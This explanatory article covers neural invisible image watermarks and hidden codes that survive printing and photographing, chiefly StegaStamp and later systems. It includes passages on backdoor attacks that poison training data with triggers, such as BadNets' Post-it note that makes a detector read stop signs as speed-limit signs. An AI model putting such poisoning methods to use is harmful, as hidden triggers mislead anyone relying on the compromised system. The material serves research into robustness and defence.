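# Invisible markers in images that survive printing and photographing, and their use as links, watermarks and backdoor triggers

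## Hidden messages, watermarks and backdoors: the ideas needed

An invisible marker is a pattern that software adds to a digital picture, too faint for people to notice but detectable by other software. Some markers can still be recovered after the picture is printed and the print is photographed with a phone. Engineers have used these markers to attach web links to photographs and to record where an image came from. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can also use one as a secret signal that changes how an image-recognition system behaves.

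Many recent markers come from a pair of neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. The encoder takes an ordinary picture (the cover image) and a short message written in bits (ones and zeros). From these it computes a faint pattern, the residual, and adds it to the picture. The decoder works out the bits from the marked picture. Developers train the two networks together, usually with a distortion layer between them that damages the marked picture with simulated blur, tilt, colour shift, noise and compression before it reaches the decoder. They score the result by bit accuracy, the share of hidden bits that the decoder reads correctly, which is 50% for guessing.

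A decoder trained to extract hidden messages reads them almost perfectly from a photographed print. But a recognition model that an attacker has tampered with often fails to respond to its secret signal after the signal has been printed and photographed, even though the same kind of encoder can produce both patterns.

### Three reasons to hide a pattern

Steganography means hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists. The opponent tries to tell whether a picture contains anything hidden. A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a picture's origin, owner or status, and its existence may be public knowledge. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), the opponent here tries to destroy or alter the mark without visibly spoiling the picture. These different opponents give designers different priorities. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social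 Platforms* (2026) ranks undetectability first for steganography and robustness first for watermarking.

The labels overlap in practice. *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) calls watermarking a form of steganography. Its system hides links in printed photographs and is named after steganography, although its main achievement is that the links survive being photographed.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The 2020 attack ISSBA makes its triggers with a StegaStamp-style encoder, but the attacked model only has to detect that the trigger is present, whereas a decoder has to distinguish one string of perhaps a hundred bits from every other. Detecting a trigger should in theory be easier than decoding a message, which makes the failures of triggers after printing more surprising.

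### What a printer and a camera do to a faint pattern

Recapture means printing or displaying an image and then photographing it. Tancik and colleagues listed the main distortions in order to simulate them, and it helps to follow one picture through. Suppose the residual lightens some pixels by a few grey levels and darkens others. (An ordinary image file stores each colour of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255; a grey level is one step on that scale.)

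A printer cannot reproduce every colour the file can specify, so it substitutes colours it can make, and the part of the residual that lay in the missing colours shrinks or changes hue. Many printers also build up shades from tiny dots of a few inks, and ink spreads a little in the paper. Both effects reduce the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The light in the room also affects the photograph. A lamp to one side brightens half the sheet, and glossy paper can reflect the light straight into the lens. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) treats reflection as a separate distortion, alongside motion blur and poor focus. Uneven light changes the background but leaves the pattern in place. Glare strong enough to turn an area pure white erases the pattern in that area.

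Poor focus and a moving hand blur the picture, which amounts to replacing each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. A residual made of broad, soft patches survives this much better than one that alternates between light and dark from pixel to pixel, which averages to nearly zero and vanishes. The camera also rarely faces the paper squarely, so a square print appears in the photo as a lopsided four-sided shape. Software can straighten it if it finds the four corners, but it has to resample the picture, computing a new grid of pixels by mixing the old ones. This smooths the detail a little more, and any error in locating the corners leaves the pattern slightly shifted or stretched.

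The sensor adds noise, a random variation in each pixel, and the camera adjusts exposure and white balance, which shifts the colours of the whole picture. Noise does less damage if the encoder has spread each bit over many pixels, because random errors partly cancel. Finally, the camera saves the picture as a JPEG, which involves cutting it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describing each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounding the amount of each pattern. This rounding tends to reduce faint, fine patterns to zero.

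Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, separate damage that weakens a mark from damage that moves it. Compression and blur weaken it, and they do most harm to faint, fine detail, where a designer would like to hide a mark because people see it least. Rotation, scaling and cropping can move the mark without weakening it, so that a decoder reads the wrong pixels. Making the mark stronger helps against compression and blur but does little against misalignment.

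### Message length, invisibility and robustness

A designer wants a long message, an invisible mark and a mark that survives damage, but getting more of one means giving up some of another. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) presents the three as the corners of a triangle. In Bistroń and Piotrowski's account, the signal a decoder can use for each piece of the message is the pattern's strength multiplied by the area that piece covers. A longer message leaves less area for each piece, so the designer must strengthen the pattern to keep the message readable, which makes the pattern easier to see.

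The same conflict appears during training. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pixel Seal* that training only for invisibility produces a mark that carries no message, while training only for robustness makes the mark easy to see. When they added a heavy penalty for changing the picture, the networks learned nothing and bit accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

Putting numbers on the conflict requires a measure of how much the picture has changed. The usual one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels (dB). To compute it, take the difference between the original and the marked image at every pixel and in every colour, square the differences, average them and take the square root. This gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change. Then

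PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMS change)

and, turned round,

RMS change = 255 / 10^(PSNR / 20).

A higher PSNR means the marked image is closer to the original. StegaStamp's 100-bit messages average 28.5 dB, which is an RMS change of 255 / 10^(28.5/20), or about 9.6 grey levels. At 37.9 dB the change is about 3.2 levels, and each additional 6 dB halves it. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025) gives 30 to 50 dB as the typical range for satisfactory quality. StegaStamp's average is below that range, so its marks change the image more than is typical.

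A longer message distorts the image more, which lowers its PSNR. Tancik and colleagues trained four versions of their networks for messages of different lengths, and tuned each until it read at least 95% of the bits correctly. PSNR fell from 29.88 dB at 50 bits to 28.50 at 100, 26.47 at 150 and 21.79 at 200. In grey levels, the error rose from roughly 8 to roughly 21. A more robust mark also distorts the image more. When Souček and colleagues changed one training setting to make their mark fainter, PSNR rose from 47.0 to 50.1 dB, but bit accuracy after a combination of cropping, darkening and compression fell from 94% to 86%.

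Nobody has shown that current systems reach the limit of this trade-off. In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) reported that typical methods hide 100 to 200 bits at an image quality above 40 dB, and calculated that the theoretical limit is orders of magnitude higher. They also trained a larger network, Chunky Seal, that hides 1,024 bits with similar quality and robustness. Their calculation covered digital distortions such as cropping, rotation and JPEG compression, so the limit for a photographed print may be much lower.

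### Why a good PSNR does not mean an invisible mark

PSNR averages the error over the whole image, so two changes with the same PSNR can differ in how visible they are. An encoder that changes every pixel by 3.2 grey levels gives a PSNR of about 38 dB. Changing one pixel in a hundred by 32 levels and leaving the rest alone gives the same PSNR, but if the altered pixels sit together in a clear sky, they form a blotch that anyone can see. The location of a change matters as much as its strength, because the eye notices a disturbance in a smooth area far more readily than in grass or hair. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) notes that marks made by neural networks are often structured patterns that show up in flat regions, or when a viewer switches back and forth between the original and the marked copy.

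Souček and colleagues found a clear case of this when they compared nine methods on 1,000 AI-generated images. The method with the best PSNR, an early version of Meta's Video Seal at 53.7 dB, left small but obvious blemishes. It scored 1.07 on a visibility scale where 1 means that 75% of observers would notice the difference. InvisMark had a lower PSNR, 46.6 dB, but scored only 0.26. The visibility scores are predictions from a model that Meta fitted to its own user studies, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain, but the blemishes are easy to see in the published images.

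*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google tested SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated images. The developers used PSNR mostly to compare versions of the watermark and relied on people to judge whether it was invisible. Outside raters saw either an original or a marked image and looked for flaws. If the rate of reported flaws did not differ significantly between original and marked images, the developers counted the mark as invisible. This is a much better test of invisibility than PSNR, but a study with few raters can miss a mark that some people see.

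### How poisoned training data creates a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the standard demonstration of a backdoor in *BadNets* (2017). Their first target was a network that recognises handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened either one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies wrong labels. Then they retrained the network on the original images and the altered copies together. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels, and in the altered copies the bright corner always indicated the attacker's label. The network therefore learned to read digits and also to give the attacker's label whenever the corner was bright. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

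Three measures describe such an attack, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them formally:

- The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.
- The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker chose.
- Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

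An attacker wants a low poisoning rate, so that nobody spots the altered examples, and a clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model, so that nobody suspects the model. In the digit experiment, the attack worked with a poisoning rate of 10%. When Gu and colleagues used the single bright pixel to make the network read one digit as another, the attack success rate was at least 99.91% for every pair of digits. The error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a buyer who tested the network on ordinary digits would have found nothing wrong.

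Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both make a model give wrong answers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to exploit a weakness already present in an unaltered model. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in an honest program. To plant a backdoor, the attacker changes the model itself, either during training or by tampering with its weights afterwards, so that it reacts to a signal of the attacker's choice. Abbasi and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks, which need both a poisoned model and a specially computed disturbance in the picture.

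The attacker chooses the trigger, so it can be a physical object. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues poisoned a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence, but the result is plausible. The note is large and brightly coloured, so blur and compression barely affect it, and the square had appeared at many sizes during training because Gu and colleagues scaled it to each sign.

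A trigger that always looks the same in training is much more fragile. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small colour images with a square of 3 by 3 pixels fixed in one corner. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in its usual place, but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. The square was just as visible, but the networks had learned its position as well as its appearance. A slightly misjudged crop of a photographed print can easily shift a trigger that far.

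## StegaStamp: invisible links in printed photographs

Tancik and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built StegaStamp to do the job of a QR code without the visible black-and-white square. They released it in 2019 and published it in 2020. They imagined people opening a web page by pointing a phone at a photograph. A photograph of vegetables at a market stall would link to the farm that grew them, and each portrait in a staff directory in a university lobby would link to that person's web page.

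### From a web link to a print and back

StegaStamp hides 100 bits, enough for about twelve characters of text, so most web addresses would not fit. Instead, the system gives each link a number, like a link shortener, and hides that number. The number takes 56 bits, another 40 are check bits that help correct reading errors, and the remaining four are unused.

The encoder receives a 100-bit message and a cover image of 400 by 400 pixels. The two must have the same shape before the network can combine them, so one layer turns the message into a grid of 50 by 50 cells and then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

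The encoder is a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture in steps and then enlarges it again. In StegaStamp the smallest version is 25 by 25, where each value summarises a large area, so the network can distinguish a patch of sky from a patch of leaves. Each enlarging step also receives the matching, more detailed version from the shrinking stage, which lets the network place its pattern precisely. The output is the residual, which consists of three small corrections for every pixel, one per colour.

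Someone then prints the marked picture and hangs it up, and a passer-by photographs it, probably at an angle and with wall around it. A separate network, the detector, finds the print in the photo. To make the detector, Tancik and colleagues retrained an existing network that sorts pixels by what they belong to, using marked pictures pasted into larger photographs. The software fits a four-sided shape around each region the detector finds and straightens the region into a 400 by 400 pixel square.

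The straightening is never exact, so the decoder starts by correcting it. Its first part, a spatial transformer, computes six numbers from the picture that describe a shift, rotation, stretch and slant, and the decoder applies these to the picture. The rest of the decoder produces 100 values between 0 and 1, and rounds each to get a bit. The phone uses the check bits to correct errors, then looks up the resulting number and opens the link.

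### Training the encoder and decoder together

For each training step, the software takes a photograph and a random message, encodes the message, damages the result, decodes it and computes a loss, which is a single number for how badly the networks did. It then adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the loss. StegaStamp's loss has four parts:

L = λ_R L_R + λ_P L_P + λ_C L_C + λ_M L_M

L_R is the size of the residual, with every change squared. L_P is the perceptual difference between the original and marked pictures, computed by a network designed to match human judgements of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. L_C penalizes the encoder when its marks are easy to detect, using a critic, a third network that learns during training to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones. L_M measures how far the decoder's output is from the true message. The λ values set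 how much each part counts.

The first three parts of the loss are lowest when the encoder leaves the picture unchanged, but the fourth requires a readable mark. At the start of training the decoder cannot read anything, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to leave the picture unchanged. Training can then get stuck with the decoder guessing, as it did in the later Pixel Seal experiment with a heavy image penalty. Tancik and colleagues avoided this by setting the three image weights to zero at first, which let the encoder change the picture without penalty. Once the decoder could read the message accurately, they raised the weights steadily and the mark faded.

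They also started the simulated damage at zero, because a decoder cannot begin learning a code from badly damaged examples. Tilting the picture disrupted training most, so they increased the tilt most slowly. The encoder also drew distracting patterns along the edges of the picture, perhaps because they helped the decoder locate it. They reduced these patterns by penalizing changes near the edges more heavily.

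Joint training gives StegaStamp's decoder a large advantage over an ordinary image-recognition network, because the decoder learns to read the patterns that its own encoder produces. Tancik and colleagues compare their task with adversarial examples, some of which also survive printing and photographing. An adversarial example has to push a network, which usually stays unchanged, towards one of roughly a thousand labels. StegaStamp's decoder has to pick out one of 2¹⁰⁰ messages, but joint training makes this easier than it sounds.

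### The distortion layer

The damage between encoder and decoder is what prepares StegaStamp for paper. For every training picture, the distortion layer draws new random values within these ranges:

- **Perspective:** each corner moves by up to 40 pixels, or 10% of the picture's width, and the software warps the picture to fit.
- **Blur:** motion blur smears the picture along a line 3 to 7 pixels wide, and poor focus spreads each pixel with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 pixels.
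- **Colour:** each colour shifts by up to 10% of its full range, the picture fades part of the way to grey, contrast changes by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5, and brightness moves by up to 30% of the range.
- **Noise:** every pixel changes at random, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the range.
- **JPEG compression:** the quality setting lies between 50 and 100.

The heaviest noise is much stronger than the mark, with a standard deviation of 51 grey levels, while the residual averages about 9.6. The decoder can still read the message because the encoder can spread each bit over many pixels. A picture of 400 by 400 pixels has 160,000 pixels, or 1,600 for each of the 100 bits. Averaging over 1,600 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of 40, the square root of 1,600, to about 1.3 grey levels. The encoder does not divide the picture into equal shares like this, but the arithmetic shows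 why a faint pattern can survive so much noise.

Every distortion also has to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in its input leads to a small, calculable change in its output. Training depends on calculating how each adjustment to the encoder would affect the decoder's mistakes, and this calculation includes the distortions. JPEG compression prevents it by rounding numbers to whole values, so that changing 0.2 to 0.21 still gives 0. Tancik and colleagues replaced the rounding with a function that turns any value x between −0.5 and 0.5 into x³ and leaves all other values unchanged. This function still shrinks small values towards zero, but its output changes with its input, so the effect of each adjustment can be calculated.

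A real printer and camera don't allow such a trace, which is one reason to simulate them. Another is the labour of collecting real examples. Light Field Messaging, a 2019 system for sending hidden messages from screens to cameras, used a network trained on more than a million photographs of screens to imitate the damage, covering 25 display-camera pairs. A similar collection for paper would also require printing the pictures. Software can simulate the damage with almost no work and vary it endlessly.

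The drawback of simulating damage is that the networks train only on the kinds the designers included. StegaStamp's simulated colour changes are the same across the whole picture, so its networks never train on a shadow across one corner or a lamp to one side. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* criticises this and describes a system trained with rendered 3D scenes instead. That system did better than StegaStamp in many of the physical scenes its developers tested.

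### The darkroom test

To test the decoder on real hardware, Tancik and colleagues hid a random 100-bit message in each of 100 photographs not used in training. They also made five marked images from a single photograph, each with a different message. They reproduced all 105 images on three printers (a consumer laser printer, an enterprise laser printer and a commercial press) and three screens (a monitor, a laptop and a phone). They photographed every version with a webcam, a phone and a DSLR camera, which gave 1,890 captures. On average, the decoder recovered 98.7% of the bits correctly.

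Half of those captures were of screens, which are easier. Averaging the published figures gives 99.2% for screens and 98.2% for paper. The printer mattered more than the camera. Mean accuracy was at least 99.2% on every camera with the commercial press, but only 95.9% to 97.0% with the enterprise laser printer. The enterprise printer also had the three lowest 5th-percentile accuracies, meaning the worst 5% of photographs scored no higher than 88% with the webcam and the phone and 86% with the DSLR. A better camera did not help, so the enterprise printer probably lost part of the mark before the photographs were taken.

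The 98.7% figure measures the decoder alone, on photographs taken in favourable conditions. The room was dark apart from fixed lights, the prints sat in a rig, the camera stood on a tripod, and the researchers cropped the photographs by hand instead of using the detector. Tancik and colleagues also filmed prints with a handheld phone, indoors and outdoors. Once the detector had found the print, the decoder often read more than 90% of the bits correctly. It also worked when an object covered part of the picture, although its training had not included covered pictures. These videos show that the system can work in ordinary surroundings, but they don't provide a failure rate, and one set of clips leaves out every detection with an accuracy of 70% or less.

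### Which simulated distortions made the difference

Tancik and colleagues also trained three weaker versions of StegaStamp with the same design. The first was trained without distortions, the second with only pixelwise distortions (noise, colour changes and JPEG compression), and the third with only spatial distortions (perspective and blur). They tested all of them on prints from the consumer printer, photographed with a phone.

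They ran the same test on earlier systems, including Light Field Messaging and HiDDeN. *Watermarking One for All* (2025) counts HiDDeN, a 2018 system, among the first to train an encoder, a distortion layer and a decoder together. HiDDeN's training covered damage to digital files, such as compression and the loss of part of the image, but not tilting or resampling.

Bit accuracy alone can mislead here, because 65% sounds like two thirds of a message. The comparison also used a measure from information theory. If each bit is right with probability p, the share of the hidden bits that even the best possible error correction could turn into a reliable message is

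C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The formula gives 1 when every bit is right and 0 at p = 0.5, where the decoder does no better than chance. The last column applies it to the measured accuracies.

| System | Distortions in training | Bit accuracy | Usable share of hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | none | 49% | 0% |
| StegaStamp | pixelwise only | 51% | 0% |
| StegaStamp | spatial only | 89% | 50% |
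| StegaStamp | all | 99% | 92% |
| HiDDeN | digital edits | 65% | 7% |
| Light Field Messaging, on paper | photographed screens | 61% | 4% |
| Light Field Messaging, on a screen | photographed screens | 93% | 63% |

The four StegaStamp versions differ only in their training, so the distortion layer accounts for the whole gap between 49% and 99%. Without it, a purpose-built decoder fails on prints just as any other network does. The spatial version comes close, but it could deliver at most about 50 reliable bits out of 100, and a link needs 56.

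Perspective and blur matter so much because they affect where the encoder can hide its message. In simulated tests, the version trained without distortions withstood noise and colour changes fairly well, but failed when the picture was slightly tilted, blurred or compressed. Its training had not discouraged it from hiding the message in fine detail, which resampling smooths away. Training with blur and tilt pushes the encoder towards broader patterns. Those patterns also survived JPEG compression, which the spatial version had not been trained on, perhaps because compression removes fine detail much as blur does.

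Tancik and colleagues tested HiDDeN with 30 bits in a picture of 128 by 128 pixels because its accuracy dropped sharply when they tried to train it for 100 bits at their own picture size, so the comparison was fairer than it may look. By the formula above, those 30 bits carry about two bits of reliable information. Light Field Messaging did well on the screens it was built for, but training on a million photographs did not make it work well on paper.

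### Repairing the wrong bits

Every bit of a link must be right, since a single wrong bit leads to a different page or to none. The simplest protection is to send each bit three times and take the majority, but that triples the length. StegaStamp uses a BCH code, a more efficient method from around 1960. It computes the 40 check bits from the 56 message bits, so only a tiny fraction of all possible 96-bit strings are valid. Any two valid strings differ in at least eleven places, so a string with five wrong bits is still closer to the original than to any other valid string, and the software can recover the original exactly. Correcting each error takes about seven check bits at this length, so 40 check bits are enough for five errors. Tancik and colleagues give a slightly lower limit of fewer than five.

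If the errors are independent, the chance of a clean read is the chance of at most five wrong bits out of 96. With p as the bit accuracy,

P(clean read) = Σ C(96, k) (1 − p)ᵏ p⁹⁶⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 5,

where C(96, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits are wrong.

At 98.7% bit accuracy, about 1.2 bits are wrong on average, and the chance of recovering the message is 99.8%. Without check bits, all 56 message bits would have to be right, and the chance would be 0.987⁵⁶, or 48%. At 88%, the accuracy for the weakest darkroom photographs, about 11.5 bits are wrong on average, and the chance falls to 2% even with check bits.

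Assuming that bit errors are independent is optimistic at the high end. Real errors cluster, because glare or a badly placed corner spoils many bits in one photograph and none in the next. In the darkroom figures, mean accuracy with the webcam and the enterprise printer was 95.9%. If errors were independent at that rate, fewer than one photograph in a thousand would have an accuracy of 88% or lower, but about one in twenty did.

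For the whole test, the formula predicts that 0.2% of captures would be unreadable. The published percentiles imply a much higher figure. In six of the 18 combinations of device and camera, at least 5% of photographs had more than five wrong bits, and with the webcam and the enterprise printer it was at least a quarter. That makes nearly 3% of all 1,890 captures, even if every other photograph was readable. (At an average of 88%, clumping would help instead, since some photographs would escape most of the errors.)

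Filming with a phone has an advantage over taking a single photograph because the software can keep trying until one frame works. At a 2% success rate per frame, thirty independent frames would give about a 45% chance of at least one success. However, frames taken within one second share the same glare and angle, so the real gain is smaller unless the user moves the phone. If error correction fails, the software discards the reading, which also protects the user from following a link that the detector has mistakenly found in an ordinary picture.

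### Where StegaStamp falls short

The mark is not fully invisible. Tancik and colleagues say that the residual is often subtle in detailed texture but sometimes shows in large smooth areas. *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) also reports visible StegaStamp artefacts in smooth regions. Training produces broad patterns that survive a camera, but these are also easy to see against a plain sky. Longer messages make the mark more visible, as the fall in PSNR from 50 to 200 bits showed. Shortening the message does not help much either, because with only 50 bits in total, error correction would leave room for fewer than a billion links.

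The detector was the main limitation in real use. It missed the print in some video frames, and Tancik and colleagues suggested training a detector together with the encoder and decoder. *Ninja Codes* (2025) takes up this idea and trains a network to locate hidden markers down to their corners, so that they can be used to calculate a camera's position. StegaStamp's detector also requires each code to fill a single square picture, so a code can't occupy just one part of a poster.

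### How far newer systems have moved the figures

Several groups have since tested their own systems against StegaStamp on real prints. Their results are hard to compare with each other because the tests used different pictures, distances and measures.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Message Embedding via Attention Flow-Based Steganography*, hid whole QR codes inside photographs. QR codes have strong built-in error correction. They also do not have to be black and white, so the network first recolours the code to suit the photograph. The researchers reused StegaStamp's distortion layer with somewhat different settings. They printed 100 marked pictures on an inkjet printer, photographed them with a phone from 11 cm, and recovered every 368-bit message, each more than six times the length of StegaStamp's link number. However, they ran the test five times and reported the best run.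 They recovered 98% of messages from 15 cm and 96% at an angle of 30 degrees. Accuracy fell to 82% with QR codes that hold 688 bits.

Print size can matter as much as angle. In *A Journey Through Steganography Security Marks*, Shadmand, Schirmer and Gonçalves studied portraits for identity documents, which are small. They printed 40 marked faces at sizes from 6 cm down to 2 cm and filmed them with a phone in uncontrolled light. Their best system, a version of StampOne from 2024, recovered every message from prints of 4 cm or larger, but only 62% at 2 cm. They label these figures "bit acc", but they must be shares of whole messages, because some of the other systems scored 0% and guessing would get half the bits right. One of those systems, RoSteALS, scored 87% to 94% on JPEG files but recovered nothing from paper.

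In *Physical Marker* (2025), Xue, Tan and colleagues hid the link in a printed logo, which is a harder cover image because it is mostly flat colour and can sit on any background. They added random backgrounds to the distortion layer and kept the mark inside the logo. They tested 20 logos with two phones and cropped the photographs by hand. On logos 4 cm wide, stuck to a box with a busy pattern, their bit accuracy was about 90%, compared with 72% to 74% for StegaStamp. Their lead is partly due to the test, because they cut away everything outside the logo before printing. This removed part of StegaStamp's mark, which was not designed for such cropping, but none of their own. They shortened the link number to 42 bits to make room for more check bits, and estimate that 88% accuracy is then enough to restore the link.

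The most recent of these tests, in *TIACam* (Tanvir, Dasgupta and Zhong, 2026), used more than 200 photographs of prints taken under varied lighting and angles. TIACam is unusual because it does not change the picture. It computes 1,024 numbers that describe the picture's content, then calculates a key that converts them into the chosen message. A reader computes the numbers again from a photograph and applies the key. The mark is therefore invisible, but the reader must already have the key for that particular picture. An owner could use it to confirm a claim to a known photograph, but a stranger's phone could not use it to discover a link. When Tanvir and colleagues applied a key to a different picture with the same caption, 84% of the bits were still correct, so much of the message is stored in the key.

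| System | Test on paper | New system | StegaStamp in the same test | PSNR, new system and StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 100 prints, 368-bit messages | 100% of messages | 75%, or 90% with the new system's distortion settings | 32.9 and 21.2 dB |
| Shadmand and colleagues | 40 faces, 6 cm down to 2 cm | 100% down to 62% of messages | 78% down to 48% | not reported |
| Xue and colleagues | 13 cm logos, 100 bits, varied distance and angle | 90% to 98% of bits | 76% to 82% | 31.6 and 30.5 dB |
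| Tanvir and colleagues | over 200 captures, 100 bits | 95.1% of bits | 91.3% | picture unchanged |

None of the newer systems exceeds the 98.2% bit accuracy that StegaStamp averaged on printed images in Berkeley. StegaStamp's own accuracy fell to 91% in one later test and to around 80% in another, so the biggest change has been in the difficulty of the tests. The newer systems are more accurate under the same conditions, and a few percentage points can matter a great deal. With StegaStamp's code of 56 message bits and 40 check bits, and assuming independent errors, 91.3% accuracy would recover the whole message 15% of the time, while 95.1% would recover it 67% of the time. HiDDeN's accuracy has hardly changed, as Tanvir and colleagues measured 65.7% on printed images, almost exactly what Tancik and colleagues had found with a shorter message.

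The newer printed marks improve on StegaStamp's image quality by a few decibels. At 31.6 to 32.9 dB, they change the picture by 5.8 to 6.7 grey levels on average, compared with StegaStamp's 9.6. Marks that only have to survive as files are much fainter. *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (2026) measured StegaStamp at about 29 to 30 dB, with more than 99% of bits correct after digital damage. Its own system exceeded 40 dB at a lower embedding strength, with some loss of accuracy. A change at 40 dB is about 2.6 grey levels, so a mark for paper still has to be more than twice as strong.

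Better distortion layers may narrow that gap, since an encoder trained against realistic damage need not guard against damage that never happens. TIACam's distortion layer is a network that searches, within plausible limits, for the damage that makes the mark hardest to read. In *Sim-to-Real*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) combine StegaStamp's approach with that of Light Field Messaging. They start from simulated damage and train a network to make it resemble real photographs, which they argue is easier than learning the whole path from a sharp picture to a photographed one. In the 2025 preprint, they needed only 900 photographs of screens for this and did not have to align each photograph with its original. Images carrying their 64-bit marks had a PSNR of 41.0 to 42.6 dB, a change of about two grey levels, but the camera was on a tripod photographing a screen, which is easier than photographing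 paper.

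## Finding a hidden code on a poster or logo without a visible frame

A decoder can read a hidden message only after other software has found the marked picture in the photo and straightened it. A phone can quickly find a QR code by the three high-contrast squares in its corners. *Learning Invisible Markers for Hidden Codes in Offline-to-online Photography* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes hidden codes whose developers added similar aids, such as a box or a barcode around the picture. But a frame takes up space and reveals that the picture contains a code, and hidden codes were supposed to avoid both of these drawbacks of QR codes.

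To undo the tilt of a flat, square code, software needs the horizontal and vertical positions of its four corners, eight numbers in all. If the code fills a whole print, the edge of the paper shows where the corners are. If it fills only part of a poster, the picture continues across the code's border, so the software can find the corners only from the mark itself, which the encoder has made as faint as possible.

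Ordinary image networks are also poorly suited to finding hidden codes. Zhao, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *DBDH*, argue that these networks respond mainly to broad shapes and shading, while hidden codes consist mostly of fine detail. Their locator first runs the photo through 62 filters that suppress smooth areas and keep the detail.

### How a network learned to make invisible markers

Jia and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained a locator together with the encoder and decoder, so that the encoder would learn to make marks that the locator could find. Their system hides its code in a patch of 96 by 96 pixels inside a picture of 256 by 256, which leaves 86% of the picture unchanged. It works in four steps:

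1. Hiding: software writes the message as a Data Matrix, a square barcode of 16 by 16 cells. The encoder combines this with the patch and produces a new patch that looks like the old one.
2. Locating: the locator examines the whole picture and produces four heat maps, one for each corner of the patch. The highest value in each map shows the most likely position.
3. Correcting: software uses the four positions to warp the patch back into a square.
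4. Recovery: the decoder turns the patch back into an image of the barcode.

The barcode has 196 data cells. Of these, 96 carry the message, and most of the rest are for error correction. StegaStamp's link numbers have 56 bits.

Jia and colleagues trained the networks in stages, much as StegaStamp was trained. They first penalized only errors in locating and reading the code, then added penalties for changing the picture. The patches now looked good, except for conspicuous marks along their edges and at their corners, which in effect formed a visible frame. The marks emerged during training, rather than by design, because they made the corners easier to locate, which reduced the loss.

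The last stage faded the frame with a heavier penalty near the edges, as in StegaStamp. The extra weight on a pixel was

w = 10 × (1 − m(a) m(b)), with m(d) = (1 − cos(πd/24)) / 2 for d below 24, and 1 otherwise,

where a and b are the pixel's distances from the nearest vertical and horizontal edges. At an edge, the extra penalty is ten times the ordinary penalty for changing a pixel. It falls to five times at 12 pixels from the edge and to zero at 24.

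Jia and colleagues measured the locator by its overlap, which is the area shared by the true patch and the located one, divided by the total area the two cover. After the last stage, the overlap rose from 0.89 to 0.93, although the markers were fainter. On the older pictures, which had stronger markers, the retrained locator reached 0.94. The extra training had therefore improved the locator, and fading the markers lowered the overlap by only about 0.01.

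### How much depends on finding the corners

Small errors in locating the patch matter because each barcode cell is only six pixels wide. If the located square is three pixels too far right and three too low, the decoder is looking at the boundaries between cells. The overlap is then

93² / (2 × 96² − 93²) = 0.88.

This fits the simulated tests fairly well. At most 4.4% of the bits were wrong when the average overlap was above 0.92, compared with 9% to 12% when it was 0.87 to 0.90.

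Jia and colleagues also compared the locator with a person marking the corners by hand. After simulated changes in brightness, contrast and colour, 2.1% of bits were wrong with the locator and 0.16% with hand-marked corners. After noise and JPEG compression, the figures were 7.6% and 1.2%. Most of the errors therefore came from locating the patch, not reading it. The locator took 0.014 seconds, and a person took about seven. A backdoored recognition model usually has no step that finds and straightens its trigger, so it has to work despite the errors that such a step would remove.

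With real cameras, the system did well at moderate angles and distances. In photos of a monitor 40 cm away, bit accuracy was 99.5% from straight ahead and at least 98.3% at angles up to 45 degrees. At 60 degrees it ranged from 91.3% to 98.7%, depending on the direction. Moving the phone between 5 and 40 cm made little difference, but accuracy fell to 95.9% at 50 cm. On paper, with varied lighting and backgrounds, accuracy averaged 98.6% with a Redmi Note 9 and 99.7% with an iPhone 10. The paper test did not vary angle and distance systematically, so the monitor results are only a rough guide to how a poster would perform.

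They also cropped each monitor photo roughly to the marked picture before running the locator, so someone has to find the picture before the system can find the patch inside it. An app could ask the user to frame the picture, but the user would then have to know that it contains a code.

The patch was much less visible in fur or grass than in sky or on a face, but its share of wrong bits was about nine percentage points higher there. The locator failed under heavy JPEG compression, strong motion blur, and tilts beyond the range in its training data.

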